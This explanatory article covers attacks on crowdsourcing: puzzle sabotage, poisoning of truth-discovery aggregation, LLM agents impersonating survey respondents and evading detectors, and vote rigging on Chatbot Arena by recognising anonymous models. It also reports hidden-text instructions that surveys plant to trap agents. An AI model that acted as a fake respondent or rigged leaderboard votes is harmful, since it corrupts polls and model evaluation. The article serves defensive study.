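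The attacker exploited a different weakness from the one in image classifiers, though. An altered image works because a trained model gives the wrong output for an input that looks normal. The puzzle board stored each piece wherever the last user had put it, so the attacker needed only access, and the volunteers could usually see that something was wrong. Some other attacks on crowds do involve calculation, such as computing false answers that a system will accept as reliable.

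### False reports in the balloon contest

Two years earlier, Cebrián had belonged to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology team that won another DARPA competition, the Network Challenge. The task, described in *Time Critical Social Mobilization* (2010), was to locate ten red weather balloons across the continental United States. The team found them all in nine hours by paying both the people who reported balloons and those who had recruited them.

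False reports were a serious problem there too. Harris reports that the team received more than 200 sightings, of which only 30 to 40 were accurate. *Crowdsourcing Dilemma* (Naroditskiy, Jennings and colleagues, 2013) mentions faked photographs of people posing as DARPA officials.

The team won anyway, partly because the reports were independent. A false sighting in Texas wastes a checker's time but doesn't affect a true one in Oregon. In the puzzle challenge, everyone worked on the same board, so one user could undo the work of hundreds. Faking a sighting is also harder than making a bad puzzle move, because a convincing photograph takes skill and may expose the person in it.

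### The crowdsourcing dilemma

Naroditskiy and colleagues, including Cebrián, asked whether rivals in a contest should expect such attacks. They modeled the contest as a game between two contestants competing for a prize worth 1. Each first decides whether to solve the task in-house or crowdsource it. An in-house solution has quality 0, while a crowdsourced one has a random quality between 0 and 1, which both contestants then see.

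Next, each contestant decides whether to attack. An attack costs *q*, a fraction of the prize, and reduces the quality of a rival's crowdsourced solution by *d*. The contestant with the better solution after any attacks wins.

Suppose both have crowdsourced, and the gap between them is smaller than *d*. The runner-up can then win by attacking, unless the leader attacks too and restores the gap. Each cell gives the leader's payoff first:

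| | Runner-up attacks | Runner-up does not attack |
|---|---|---|
| Leader attacks | 1 − *q*, −*q* | 1 − *q*, 0 |
| Leader does not attack | 0, 1 − *q* | 1, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the runner-up is sure to attack, the leader should attack too, but then the runner-up would do better to save the cost of attacking. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, both therefore choose at random. The leader gets 1 − *q* by attacking and wins without attacking only if the runner-up holds back, so he is indifferent when the runner-up attacks with probability *q*. By the same reasoning, the runner-up is indifferent when the leader attacks with probability 1 − *q*.

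If an attack costs 0.2, the leader attacks 80% of the time and the runner-up 20%. The runner-up wins only when he attacks and the leader does not, which happens 4% of the time. If the cost rises to 0.6, the leader attacks 40% of the time and the runner-up 60%, and the runner-up wins 36% of the time. The expected number of attacks is one in both cases. Making attacks more expensive helps the weaker contestant because the leader attacks less often to defend his lead.

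### Whether to crowdsource at all

Before the qualities are known, two contestants who both crowdsource can each expect

$$\frac12 - \Big(d-\frac{d^2}{2}\Big)q$$

If both competitors work in-house, each has an expected payoff of 1/2, because there is no crowd to attack. If only one crowdsources, its expected payoff is 1 − *d* and its rival's is *d*(1 − *q*).

If an attack does damage of 0.6 and costs 0.3, two teams that both crowdsource can each expect a payoff of 0.5 − 0.42 × 0.3, or about 0.37. This outcome is not stable, because either team could switch to in-house work and expect 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If both teams work in-house, the outcome is stable, because a team that switched to crowdsourcing would expect 0.4 instead of 0.5.

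Raising the cost to 0.7 makes crowdsourcing by both stable as well, because each then expects about 0.21 and would get only 0.18 by switching. But both would still be better off in-house, with 0.5 each. In general, crowdsourcing by both is an equilibrium at damage levels above 1/2 only if

$$q \ge \frac{2d-1}{d^2}$$

At damage levels below 1/2, the only equilibrium is for both contestants to crowdsource, whatever an attack costs. With damage of 0.4 and a cost of 0.3, for example, each contestant's expected payoff is about 0.40. Both would do better if neither crowdsourced, but each has a reason to start. Naroditskiy and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two people acting in their own interest leave each other worse off. They conclude that organisers should limit the damage an attack can do instead of trying to make attacks expensive.

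### When a higher cost does deter

The claim that a higher cost never deters attacks depends on attacks always succeeding. The published version, *Crowdsourcing contest dilemma* (2014), also covers attacks that can fail. Suppose the contestants are closely matched and each attack has a 50% chance of success. At a cost below 0.25, both attack, and the runner-up wins a quarter of the time. Between 0.25 and 0.5, only the runner-up attacks, and wins half the time. Above 0.5, nobody attacks. A modest increase in cost can therefore make the outcome worse, while a large enough increase stops the attacks.

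In Cebrián's own model, neither crowdsourcing contestant attacks if the gap between them is too large for an attack to close, even when attacks always succeed. He nevertheless told Harris that the expected outcome was "for everyone to attack, regardless of how difficult an attack is", which is a broader claim than the model supports.

The game also accounts only for who wins, not for the quality of the winning solution. It therefore looks ideal for both players to work in-house, even though crowdsourcing should produce better solutions. An organiser who wants the documents read might prefer a crowdsourced solution damaged by sabotage to a poor in-house one that was not attacked.

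The model also does not explain the best-documented attack. In the model, a contestant who cannot win has no reason to attack, but Adam and a friend, competing as a team of two, ranked somewhere in the top 50 and did not expect to win. Adam told Harris that he did it for fun, and in his email to the San Diego team he called crowdsourcing "basically cheating". A larger prize or a higher cost of attacking might change the plans of a contestant who hopes to win, but would matter less to someone who enjoys the sabotage.

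Limiting the damage would help against both. Harris notes that the San Diego team had no time to restrict access to finished sections of the puzzle. Stefanovitch and colleagues recommend automatic monitoring that can temporarily close part of a system when it detects unusual activity. They warn against simply paying volunteers for repairs, because a volunteer could then make money by fixing damage done by an accomplice.

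## False answers that defeat truth discovery

Unlike the puzzle board, which accepted every move, a service that collects answers can check its workers against one another. It can ask several people the same question and give less weight to those who often disagree with the rest. Such methods, known as truth discovery, estimate the true answers and the workers' reliability together, using only the conflicting answers.

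### Estimating answers and reliability together

A crowdsourcing service may ask workers for a number for each of many items, such as tomorrow's temperature in a city or the strength of feeling in a text. A plain average of their answers gives a careless worker as much weight as a careful one. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presents attacks on two methods that try to avoid this problem.

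CRH, short for "conflict resolution on heterogeneous data", starts with equal weights and alternates between two steps. It estimates the answer to item *i* as the weighted average of the workers' answers:

$$x_i = \frac{\sum_u w_u\, x_i^u}{\sum_u w_u}$$

Here *x_i^u* is the answer of worker *u* and *w_u* is his weight. CRH then adds up the squared distances between each worker's answers and these estimates. This total is his error *E_u*, and his new weight is

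$$w_u = \log\frac{\sum_k E_k}{E_u}$$

A worker responsible for half of the total error gets a weight of log 2, or 0.69, and one responsible for 1% gets log 100, or 4.6. The new weights change the averages, which change the errors, so CRH repeats the two steps until the weights and averages converge.

GTM, the "Gaussian truth model", estimates each worker's variance, which is roughly their average squared error, and weights their answers by its inverse. It also includes prior assumptions about the answers and variances, which matter most where data are scarce. Neither method has access to the correct answers, so both measure a worker's reliability by how close their answers are to the weighted average.

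### Lying about one item in a hundred

Suppose four honest workers are each off by 1 on all 100 items, and a fifth worker is an attacker. As a first approximation, we can measure errors from the truth and assume that the honest errors cancel on each item, with two answers too high and two too low. Each honest worker's squared errors add up to 100.

If the attacker is off by 10 on every item, his squared errors add up to 10,000 and the total for all five workers is 10,400. An honest worker's weight is log(10,400/100), or 4.64, and the attacker's is log(10,400/10,000), or 0.04. The attacker has 0.2% of the total weight, so he moves each answer by 0.02.

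Suppose the attacker gives the exact answer to 99 items and lies by 10 on the last one. His squared errors add up to 100, the same as everyone else's, so he gets 20% of the weight and moves that answer by 2.

| Items on which the attacker lies by 10 | His share of the weight | Shift in each of those answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.2% | 0.02 |
| 10 | 3.1% | 0.31 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 1.33 |
| 1 | 20% | 2.00 |

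If one of five workers lies by 10, a plain average always moves by 2. CRH therefore protects well against a worker who lies on every question, but on this first pass it gives no protection against one who lies only once.

Further rounds make the single lie more damaging. CRH measures errors from its own estimates. Its estimate for the attacked item has moved towards the attacker, so his measured error there falls from 10 to 8. His weight therefore rises, and the shift in the answer grows to 2.5 in the next round and settles at about 2.7. The service would do better against this attacker with a plain average that ignores reliability. GTM has the same weakness. If its prior assumptions have little influence, the attacker's share in the first pass is 0.25% when he lies everywhere and 20% when he lies once.

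In *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, Tahmasebian describes how attackers disguise themselves by answering some tasks reliably, so that truth discovery gives more weight to their wrong answers on others.

### Computing the false answers

An attacker with several fake workers and dozens of targets has to decide which items to lie about and by how much. Fang and colleagues write this as a bilevel problem:

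$$\max_{a}\; \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t\in T}(\hat x_t - x_t)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad (\hat x,\hat w)=\mathrm{CRH}(\text{honest answers},\,a)$$

*T* is the set of targeted items, *a* stands for all the false answers, and *x_t* and *x̂_t* are the estimates for item *t* before and after the attack. The inner problem is CRH run on the honest and false answers together. In an attack on GTM, GTM replaces CRH.

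The attacker can add a limited number of fake workers but cannot change anyone else's answers. Each false answer must fall between the lowest and highest honest answers to the same item, so that a simple outlier check does not catch it. In the five-worker example, this rule would reduce the lie from 10 to 1. The attack therefore works best on items where honest workers disagree widely.

Bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, so Fang and colleagues settle for an approximate method. The attacker holds the false answers fixed and runs CRH until it settles, which gives him the estimates and the weights. He then holds the weights fixed and adjusts the answer of each fake worker *v* to each target *t*:

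$$a_t^v \leftarrow \Pi\Big(a_t^v + \eta\cdot 2(\hat x_t - x_t)\,\frac{w_v}{\sum_u w_u}\Big)$$

Here η is the step size, and Π projects the answer back into the honest range. This is projected gradient ascent, as in the image attacks, except that the attacker runs CRH again after every step.

The formula changes a fake worker's answers most on items whose estimates have already moved and where that worker has a large share of the weight. It treats the weights as fixed, so it does not account for the weight the worker will lose by giving a less accurate answer. The attacker sees this loss only when he runs CRH again. The resulting attack is not guaranteed to be the best possible, but Fang and colleagues report that it leaves alone targets where it has little chance of increasing the error. The fake workers then resemble honest ones on those items, which raises their weight on the others.

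### Results on three datasets

Fang and colleagues tested the attack on simulated workers and on two real datasets. In the Emotion data, people rated the strength of an emotion in short texts on a scale from −100 to 100. In the Weather data, the "workers" were sources of temperature forecasts for 88 American cities, taken from three weather websites.

| Dataset | Workers | Items | Answers | Items attacked |
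|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 500 | 4,000 | 50,000 | 400 |
| Emotion | 38 | 700 | 7,000 | 60 |
| Weather | 152 | 7,568 | 936,989 | 100 |

In the full-knowledge tests, the attacker knew the aggregation method and every honest answer. This is plausible where the answers are public, as when weather stations post their readings. On the Emotion data, when 10% of the workers were fake, the attack on CRH produced a mean squared error of 93.69, or a typical shift of about 9.7 points on the 200-point scale. This error compares the estimates after the attack with those before it, not with the truth, so some of the shifts may have corrected mistakes.

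In this dataset, 10% is four fake workers. Each targeted text had ten honest ratings and one false one. If all eleven ratings had equal weight, the false one would have to be about 106 points from the honest average to move the average by 9.7 points. The fake workers probably had more weight than the honest ones. In a test with 20% fake workers, Fang and colleagues found that CRH gave them higher weights than the honest workers, and GTM gave them smaller variances.

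Part of this advantage may come from how few questions the fake workers answered. CRH, as Fang and colleagues print it, adds up a worker's errors instead of averaging them, so someone who answers few items has a small total. Each fake worker on the Emotion data rated about 15 texts, while the honest workers rated 184 on average. But two cruder attacks benefited in the same way and did less damage. In one, the fake workers gave random answers within the honest range, and in the other, they always gave the highest honest answer. The attack also worked on GTM, which comes close to averaging each worker's errors.

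In the partial-knowledge tests, the attacker still knew the method but had only some of the honest answers to the targeted items, perhaps from bribed workers or stolen accounts. To estimate what CRH would have concluded without the attack, the attacker drew 500 random samples from the known answers, computed an estimate from each, and averaged the results, a technique called bootstrapping. With 20% fake workers, this attack did more damage than the two crude ones in most cases, and the damage increased as the attacker knew more answers. Bootstrapping helped only slightly.

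### Attacks on yes-or-no answers

Three years earlier, in *Attack under Disguise*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) had used the same approach to attack the Dawid–Skene model, a standard method for combining workers' answers to questions with two possible answers. For each worker, the model estimates α, how often the worker says yes when the truth is yes, and β, how often the worker says no when the truth is no.

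If both rates equal *r* and the two answers are equally likely beforehand, each answer from this worker adds log(*r*/(1 − *r*)) to the log-odds in its favour. This value is 1.1 for a worker who is right 75% of the time and 2.9 for one who is right 95% of the time, so a fake worker with a 95% record can outvote two honest workers with 75% records. For a worker who is right only 10% of the time, the value is −2.2, so his yes counts as evidence for no. Constantly contradicting honest workers can therefore help the service, although it is a sensible attack on a majority vote.

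Miao and colleagues therefore reward the attacker for credibility as well as damage. He maximises

$$(\text{number of answers changed}) + \lambda\sum_v(\alpha_v+\beta_v)$$

where the sum runs over the fake workers and λ sets the value of their estimated reliability. The first term jumps in whole numbers, and a yes or no cannot change gradually. The researchers replaced the count with a smooth curve and let each false answer take any value from 0 to 1. They then ran projected gradient ascent, re-estimated the Dawid–Skene model in each round, and rounded the answers at the end.

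One test used 2,134 photographs of smiling faces, which 64 people had sorted into smiles of enjoyment and other smiles. When 27% of the workers were fake, the attack changed the verdict on nearly half of the photographs. Random answers and constant contradiction had very little effect. Even two fake workers giving 250 answers each changed more than 10% of the verdicts.

False answers were much less effective against a collection of 1,000 tweets about companies, changing no more than about 2% of the verdicts. Each tweet had 20 honest answers, compared with about eight for each photograph. Workers had also judged whether pairs of product descriptions referred to the same product. These verdicts changed less often than those on the photographs, even though each pair had only three answers, so the number of answers is only part of the explanation. People may agree more about whether two descriptions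 match than about whether a smile is sincere.

The attack still beat both crude strategies when the attacker knew the honest answers to only 30% of the items and had his workers answer only those. In a companion paper, Miao, Li and colleagues applied the idea to crowd sensing, in which contributors supply measurements, and tested it on a working system.

### Two defences and what they assume

Fang and colleagues proposed one defence that limits the effect of false answers and another that removes the workers who give them. The service can use the first, the median of weighted averages, without knowing that it is under attack. For each item, the server sorts the workers by their answers and divides the list into four or five groups. It then computes a weighted average within each group and takes the median of these averages.

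Since the groups are in order, the median of the five group averages is the average of the middle group, so the top and bottom 40% of the answers have no direct effect. In the five-worker example, with one worker in each group, the attacked answer moves by 1 whether the lie is 10 or 1,000.

In the other defence, called maximising the influence of estimation, the server looks for workers whose removal would change the estimates most. It scores each worker by adding up the squared changes across all items and dividing by the number of items that worker answered. It then removes the highest-scoring workers and runs CRH on the rest. This defence requires knowing that an attack is happening and how many workers are fake, but not which items are under attack.

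A real service would have to guess that number. Guessing too low would leave some attackers in place, and guessing too high would remove honest workers, possibly the best ones, since an accurate worker with a high weight is also influential. The method also scores workers one at a time. When several fake workers give the same false answer, removing one may change little because the others remain.

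Both defences substantially reduced the error. Removal worked better, although Fang and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly because removal relies on more information. With 30% fake workers on the Weather data, the median defence still left a squared error of 14.57, which corresponds to about 3.8 degrees.

These tests favour the defences because Fang and colleagues computed the false answers against plain CRH or GTM and then submitted them to the defended system, which measures how well the attack transfers. An adaptive attacker who knew about the median could place his answers in the middle group, where they still count. The tests also kept honest workers in the majority on every item. If fake workers outnumber honest ones, closeness to the consensus no longer indicates honesty, so the cost of a fake worker matters a great deal.

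### What a fake respondent costs

A fake worker needs an account and someone to do the ordinary work that makes his false answers credible, and people already sell both. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a global industry of people who fill out surveys for money under false pretences. It also mentions Facebook posts offering worker accounts for Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks.

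Language models can now answer surveys in place of people. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes surveys as an invented person. It gives the model an age, income, education and party, and keeps a record of earlier answers so that later ones are consistent with them. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, it made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts at the questions that survey companies use to catch inattentive people. Westwood reports that completing a survey that pays $1.50 costs about 5 cents.

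A small number of fake respondents can change which candidate leads a close poll. Among 1,600 people, a lead of one percentage point is 16 people. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 fake respondents would have reversed the leader in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. When he instructed his program to favour the Republicans but report its party affiliation truthfully, support for the Republican candidate in 2028 rose from 38.3% to 97.3%. The mix of reported affiliations hardly changed, so a pollster who adjusts the sample by party would see nothing unusual in it.

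The price has since fallen further for anyone with suitable hardware. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, ran nine AI agents through the same survey 40 times each. Three used freely downloadable models and a free browser extension on a single computer with a high-end graphics card, so each survey cost only electricity. The other six used commercial services and cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey.

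### Detecting automated respondents

Westwood's tests took answers directly from the language model and bypassed the part of his program that moves the mouse and types. The way an agent types can reveal that it isn't a person. Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tried 12 detection tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person. Five tests flagged many agents and very few people, and the best looked for unnaturally fast or regular typing, too few keystrokes, and suspicious pasting. Others used instructions in transparent text, which an agent reads and a person cannot see, or tasks easy for a language model but hard for most people.

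Together, the five tests flagged 2.4% of the people and every commercial agent that worked alone. They also flagged all six agents that independent experts, who didn't know the tests, had designed to avoid detection. They missed some agents that had a person's help and one whose designer knew all the tests and could practise on the survey. The final version of this adaptive agent passed every test its designer tried to evade, but it took 22.5 minutes, compared with 8.2 for a person, and cost $6.23 for a survey that paid $1.

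Zhang and colleagues conclude that such an agent could not earn money. That would deter someone who fills out surveys for profit, but a saboteur doesn't need one. At those prices, 52 undetected responses would cost him about $270 after he collected the payments, a trivial sum for someone who wants to change the result of a national poll. Westwood acknowledges that it is harder to obtain 52 accounts and get the polling company to select them.

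Cheaper agents are easier to detect, though not always by the same check. Each of Rilla and colleagues' nine agents failed at least one check, but no check caught all nine. The three free agents never pasted text and rarely failed Google's reCAPTCHA test, but they always followed one of the hidden instructions, and their written answers differed most from people's. None of the nine agents had been adapted to the checks, and an attacker who knew about the hidden instruction could presumably filter it out. In 270 trial runs for *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), some commercial agents refused to take part on ethical grounds, and Perplexity's agent was detectable because it pasted its answers.

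### How common they are

Estimates of how many respondents are automated differ with the platform and the test. Zhang and colleagues checked seven platforms, where the share of respondents who failed at least one of five tests ranged from 6% on Prolific, which recruits people for research, to 41% on MTurk. The Prolific figure did not differ significantly from the 2.4% for people tested in person. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

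Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports lower figures from a preprint, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*. The study's detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies and around 16% of 400 from MTurk. The flagged answers were poor, whereas AI chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure of quality, so the flagged answers probably came from old-fashioned scripts. Prolific funded the study and built the detector. Westwood objected that outsiders could not check the results because Prolific had not released the detector.

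In *Reply to Westwood* (2026), Rothschild, Barari and colleagues argue that passing one survey is much easier than surviving on a platform that tracks accounts, devices and behaviour over time. Two of the five have worked for or advised Prolific, and the journal that published Westwood's paper rejected their reply. Their argument is still reasonable, and it also applies to truth discovery. A platform that checks identities thoroughly makes each fake worker expensive, even if the answers cost little.

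These studies are about surveys, which do not usually estimate how reliable each respondent is. To influence the result of truth discovery, a fake worker must be right most of the time, and in the attacks by Fang, Miao and their colleagues, he needs other people's answers to do that. A language model that can do the task could supply the correct answers, so an attacker would need less knowledge and less money. None of these researchers tested language models against truth discovery.

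Honest workers who consult a language model can cause a similar problem without any attacker. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a finding that 34% of participants on a major platform had used a language model to answer open-ended questions, and that AI-written answers were more alike than human ones. If three of ten workers copy the same error of 10 from the same model, a plain average moves by 3, whereas independent errors would partly cancel. CRH may then treat their agreement as a sign of reliability. The same paper also reports that AI use shows up in patterns across a person's whole set of answers. A service could use these patterns to look for workers whose answers are too similar, but it would risk penalising people who agree because they are right.

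## Vote rigging on Chatbot Arena

Some services pool opinions instead of facts, so they can't judge a voter's reliability against correct answers. Arena, the best-known ranking of AI language models, is one of them. It began as Chatbot Arena, a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, and later became LMArena. It took its current name on 28 January 2026, according to Local AI Master, an independent guide. In June 2026, Arena claimed more than 10 million monthly users and over 82 million votes.

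On Chatbot Arena, a user types a prompt and receives answers from two randomly chosen, unnamed models. The user votes for the better answer or declares a tie, and the site then reveals the models' names. Each such contest is called a battle. The votes determine the models' ranks, and a high rank is good publicity for a model's maker, so companies and their supporters have a reason to cheat. Rigged votes are a form of poisoning by injection.

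### From votes to a ranking

Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives each language model *i* a rating *r_i* and assumes that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

The 400-point scale comes from the Elo system for rating chess players. Two models with equal ratings each win half the time. A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

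The site chooses the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes most probable. At the best fit, leaving ties aside, every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

$$\sum_j n_{tj}\,P(t \text{ beats } j) = W_t$$

Here *n_tj* is the number of battles between models *t* and *j*, and *W_t* is the number that *t* has won in total.

An attacker needs relatively few votes to change the order of models with close scores. A 5-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only 50.7%. Suppose a model has won 5,000 of 10,000 battles against opponents with the same rating. To gain 5 points, its ratio of wins to losses must rise from 1 to 10^(5/400), or 1.029, which takes about 146 extra wins. A new model with 1,000 votes would need about 15, and an established one with 100,000 would need about 1,460.

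The rigger also has to wait for the model to appear. If the site draws evenly from 190 models, each appears in about 1% of battles, so casting 146 votes for one model requires about 14,000 battles. New models are easier targets because they have few votes and the site often shows them more.

### How anonymity fails

To vote for a particular model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. The crudest way is to ask the model what it is. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found that one such question identified each model they tested more than 90% of the time, though most models named only their family, not the exact version. The site also discards votes from conversations that mention model names.

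Models can also be recognised by their wording. Huang and colleagues took 200 prompts of each of eight types and collected 50 answers to each prompt from each of 22 models. For each prompt and target model, they trained a simple classifier using only how often each word occurs. On ordinary English prompts, it distinguished the target's answers from other models' with 92–96% accuracy for seven leading models. Using only the number of words in each answer gave 67–78% accuracy. Mathematical and foreign-language prompts worked better still, and with the best prompts accuracy exceeded 95% for most models.

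A model's owner can recognize its answers more easily, either by recording everything the model writes and looking up each answer, or by adding a hidden statistical watermark to its text.

Because the target is rare, a classifier with 95% accuracy can make more false identifications than correct ones. If the target appears in 150 of 10,000 battles and the classifier is wrong about 5% of answers, it will find the target in about 143 battles but mistake another model for it in about 960 others. The resulting mistaken votes are spread over many models and have little effect on the target's rating, but they may make the rigger's account look odd. The rigger can reduce them by voting only when the classifier's confidence is very high.

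### Votes for the target

Huang and colleagues tested the attack offline on 1.67 million past votes. The Chatbot Arena team provided the simulation software and helped write the paper. In the simulation, the attacker recognised the target with 95% accuracy, voted for or against it, and abstained from all other battles. The table gives some of the results.

| Change in rank | Votes | Battles |
|---|---|---|
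| 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 3rd to 4th | 3,125 | 196,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

Huang and colleagues say the attack takes roughly a thousand votes. These votes are about 1.5% of the battles, which is how often any one of 129 models would appear in a battle, so the counts seem to leave out votes cast for the wrong model by mistake. The number of battles is a better measure of the attacker's work, since the attacker must submit a prompt and check the answers in each one.

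### Votes on other models

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, found that attackers can influence a target model's rating by voting in battles where it does not appear. The site estimates all the ratings together, so a vote on any pair of models can affect the ratings of the others.

Suppose the target has won half its battles against model A, and the rigger votes for A against other opponents. A's rating rises, so the formula predicts fewer wins for the target against A than it actually had. The target's rating must then rise to match its record. If A is one of 100 equally rated opponents that the target has met equally often, a 5-point rise for A lifts the target by about 0.05 points. A's other opponents also gain, so the rigger benefits only if the target gains more than its nearest rivals. Voting against the model ranked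 just above the target is more direct, and it helps the target no matter which opponent that model faces.

In Min and colleagues' method, a classifier identifies both models in a battle. The attacker then computes what the ratings would be after a vote for either model, a tie or an abstention, and chooses the option that most improves the target model's position relative to the model ranked just above it. This is a greedy algorithm for a bilevel optimization problem. The calculation requires the voting history, much of which the site had published. Another version needs only the public ratings and uses the simpler Elo update, which adjusts the ratings of the two competing models after each battle.

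The researchers simulated both versions on about 1.7 million votes over 129 models. For six models that started at an average rank of 92, the first version produced these average gains when the attacker knew every model's identity:

| Battles the attacker takes part in | Votes only on the target | Votes in every battle |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 place | 5 places |
| 20,000 | 5 places | 10 places |
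| 50,000 | 13 places | 22 places |

Min and colleagues state that "hundreds" of votes can improve a model's rank, although the smallest number in their tables is 5,000. Those 5,000 votes raise a model five places, which is about 1,000 votes per place. Huang and colleagues also give a figure of a thousand votes, but they count only battles with the target, while Min and colleagues count every battle. Min and colleagues' method therefore needs far fewer battles in total, even though the two figures are similar.

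The leading models were harder to move up. Across 22 other models, many of them near the top, voting in every battle raised a model by about two places on average, compared with about one for voting only on the target. GPT-4o rose from third to second at best, and GPT-4o mini stayed in fourth place.

The attack also worked under less favourable conditions. With 20,000 battles, the first version raised the target five places even when the target never appeared in them. When the attacker could not identify the models in half the battles, the gain fell from ten places to four. Adding 100,000 votes from ordinary users hardly changed the result.

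In a more realistic test, Min and colleagues trained a classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it identified the correct one 79% of the time on prompts it had not seen. With this classifier, the first version raised four models by an average of five places, and the version that needs only public ratings raised them by about three. Voting only on the target gained about two places, even with perfect identification. But the simulated ranking used only about 23,000 votes, so each false vote had far more weight than it would on the real site.

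### What the defences cost an attacker

Huang and colleagues write the cost of an attack as

$$\lceil N/m \rceil\, c_{\text{account}} + N\,c_{\text{action}} + c_{\text{detector}}$$

where *N* is the number of actions the attacker needs, *m* is the number the site allows per account, and the three *c* terms are the prices of an account, an action and the classifier. In their experiments, the classifier cost at most $440. If the site had no defences, one account would be enough and that would be almost the whole bill.

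A compulsory login makes accounts more expensive, because each one needs an email address, a phone number or a social-media profile. Most honest users already have these, although some may behave differently once they are no longer anonymous. Rate limits reduce *m*. If accounts cost $1 each and the attacker needs 35,000 battles to push the top model into second place, a limit of 100 battles per account makes the attack cost $350, and a limit of 10 makes it cost $3,500. Requiring a CAPTCHA for every battle would add $70 if a commercial service solves them for a fifth of a cent each.

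Rejecting prompts that someone has already used looks like a much stronger defense, but only against an attacker who needs a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues' attacker would pay about $2.20 per classifier, so 35,000 battles would cost $77,000. Min and colleagues' classifier works on new prompts without retraining, so a rigger who used it would pay for the training once and avoid most of this cost.

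The site can also look for unusual voters. Huang and colleagues' test calculates how probable a user's votes would be if the user shared the preferences of ordinary users. Suppose a model normally wins 30% of its battles against certain opponents. Four votes for it in a row have a probability of 0.3⁴, or 0.8%, which is below the test's 1% threshold. Against opponents of equal strength, four wins in a row are as probable as any other sequence of four results, so this simple test would not flag them. The test is weakest where ratings are close, which is also where rigging takes the fewest votes.

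The test caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target, but not those who followed the public ranking in those battles. To catch attackers who followed the ranking, the site could publish slightly altered ratings, so that anyone who relied on them would vote differently from real users. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but made the published ranking less accurate.

Min and colleagues tried to evade this test too. When their attacker voted normally in about 20% of battles, the detection rate fell to 20%, and the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. The version that uses only public ratings was hard to detect even without these normal votes. A rule that suspended users for giving the same response 100 times in a row removed 80% of the gain from voting only on the target, but an attacker can avoid suspension by varying votes in the other battles.

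They also tested a filter on individual votes, which doesn't depend on recognising accounts. It discards a vote for the weaker model if the stronger one had more than a 70% chance of winning, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 147 points. The attacker still gained six or seven places. The filter would also discard honest votes, so a model that wins 28% of its battles against a favourite would get no credit for those wins. A newly improved model could then have trouble rising, because its early wins over much higher-rated models wouldn't count.

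### What the site has adopted

Chatbot Arena already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users before it worked with Huang and colleagues. In January 2025, the team was adding a login and Google's reCAPTCHA test. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns on 17 September 2025. On 13 January 2026, it began applying its filter for leaked model names more consistently, which changed the rankings very little.

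In May 2026, Arena began to count votes from its ordinary chat sessions, in which a user talks to a model of their choice. It turns 10% of these sessions into battles between two random models. The extra honest votes should make rigging harder, because a false vote moves a rating less when the total is larger. The new votes also brought two biases. Users favoured the answer on the left, and models did better if they came from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena corrects for both with extra terms in the Bradley–Terry formula, using the position of each answer and the company that made each model. It can't correct for dishonest votes in the same way, because they aren't labelled.

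Chatbot Arena's operators said in January 2025 that they were not aware of any attempt to manipulate the ranking. There is no confirmed case in the site's changelog from August 2025 to October 2026 either, but the changelog mainly covers new models and changes of method, so a case might not appear there.

### Bets on the leaderboard

People with no connection to an AI company can now profit from rigging. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target* describes a bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026, hosted by Polymarket, a site where people trade on future events. The winner will be the company at the top of Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern Time on 31 December. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* shows $447,000 in trading on a similar bet about one company in 2025.

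Such a bet weakens any defence that removes false votes afterwards, because the bet may pay out before the votes are removed. Castle, which sells protection against bots, gives an example from June 2026, when a song briefly topped Spotify's US chart. Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams and moved the song down to fourth place, but the betting site Kalshi had already paid out on the original chart. Nobody has shown that the fake streams came from people who had placed bets. Castle reports no similar case on Arena.

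### Changing the ranking without a false vote

A company can also improve its position by choosing which scores to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study, found that a few companies had privately tested several variants of their models on Chatbot Arena and could choose to publish only the best score. It counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released its Llama 4 models. One co-author, Sara Hooker, then headed the research arm of Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

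Part of the benefit of testing several variants is luck. Arena tests an unreleased model until it has at least 1,000 votes, and usually more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the model's rating has a standard error of about 11 points. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and picks the one with the highest score, that score will be about 22 points too high on average, even if every vote is honest. A company that tests only two variants gains about 6 points.

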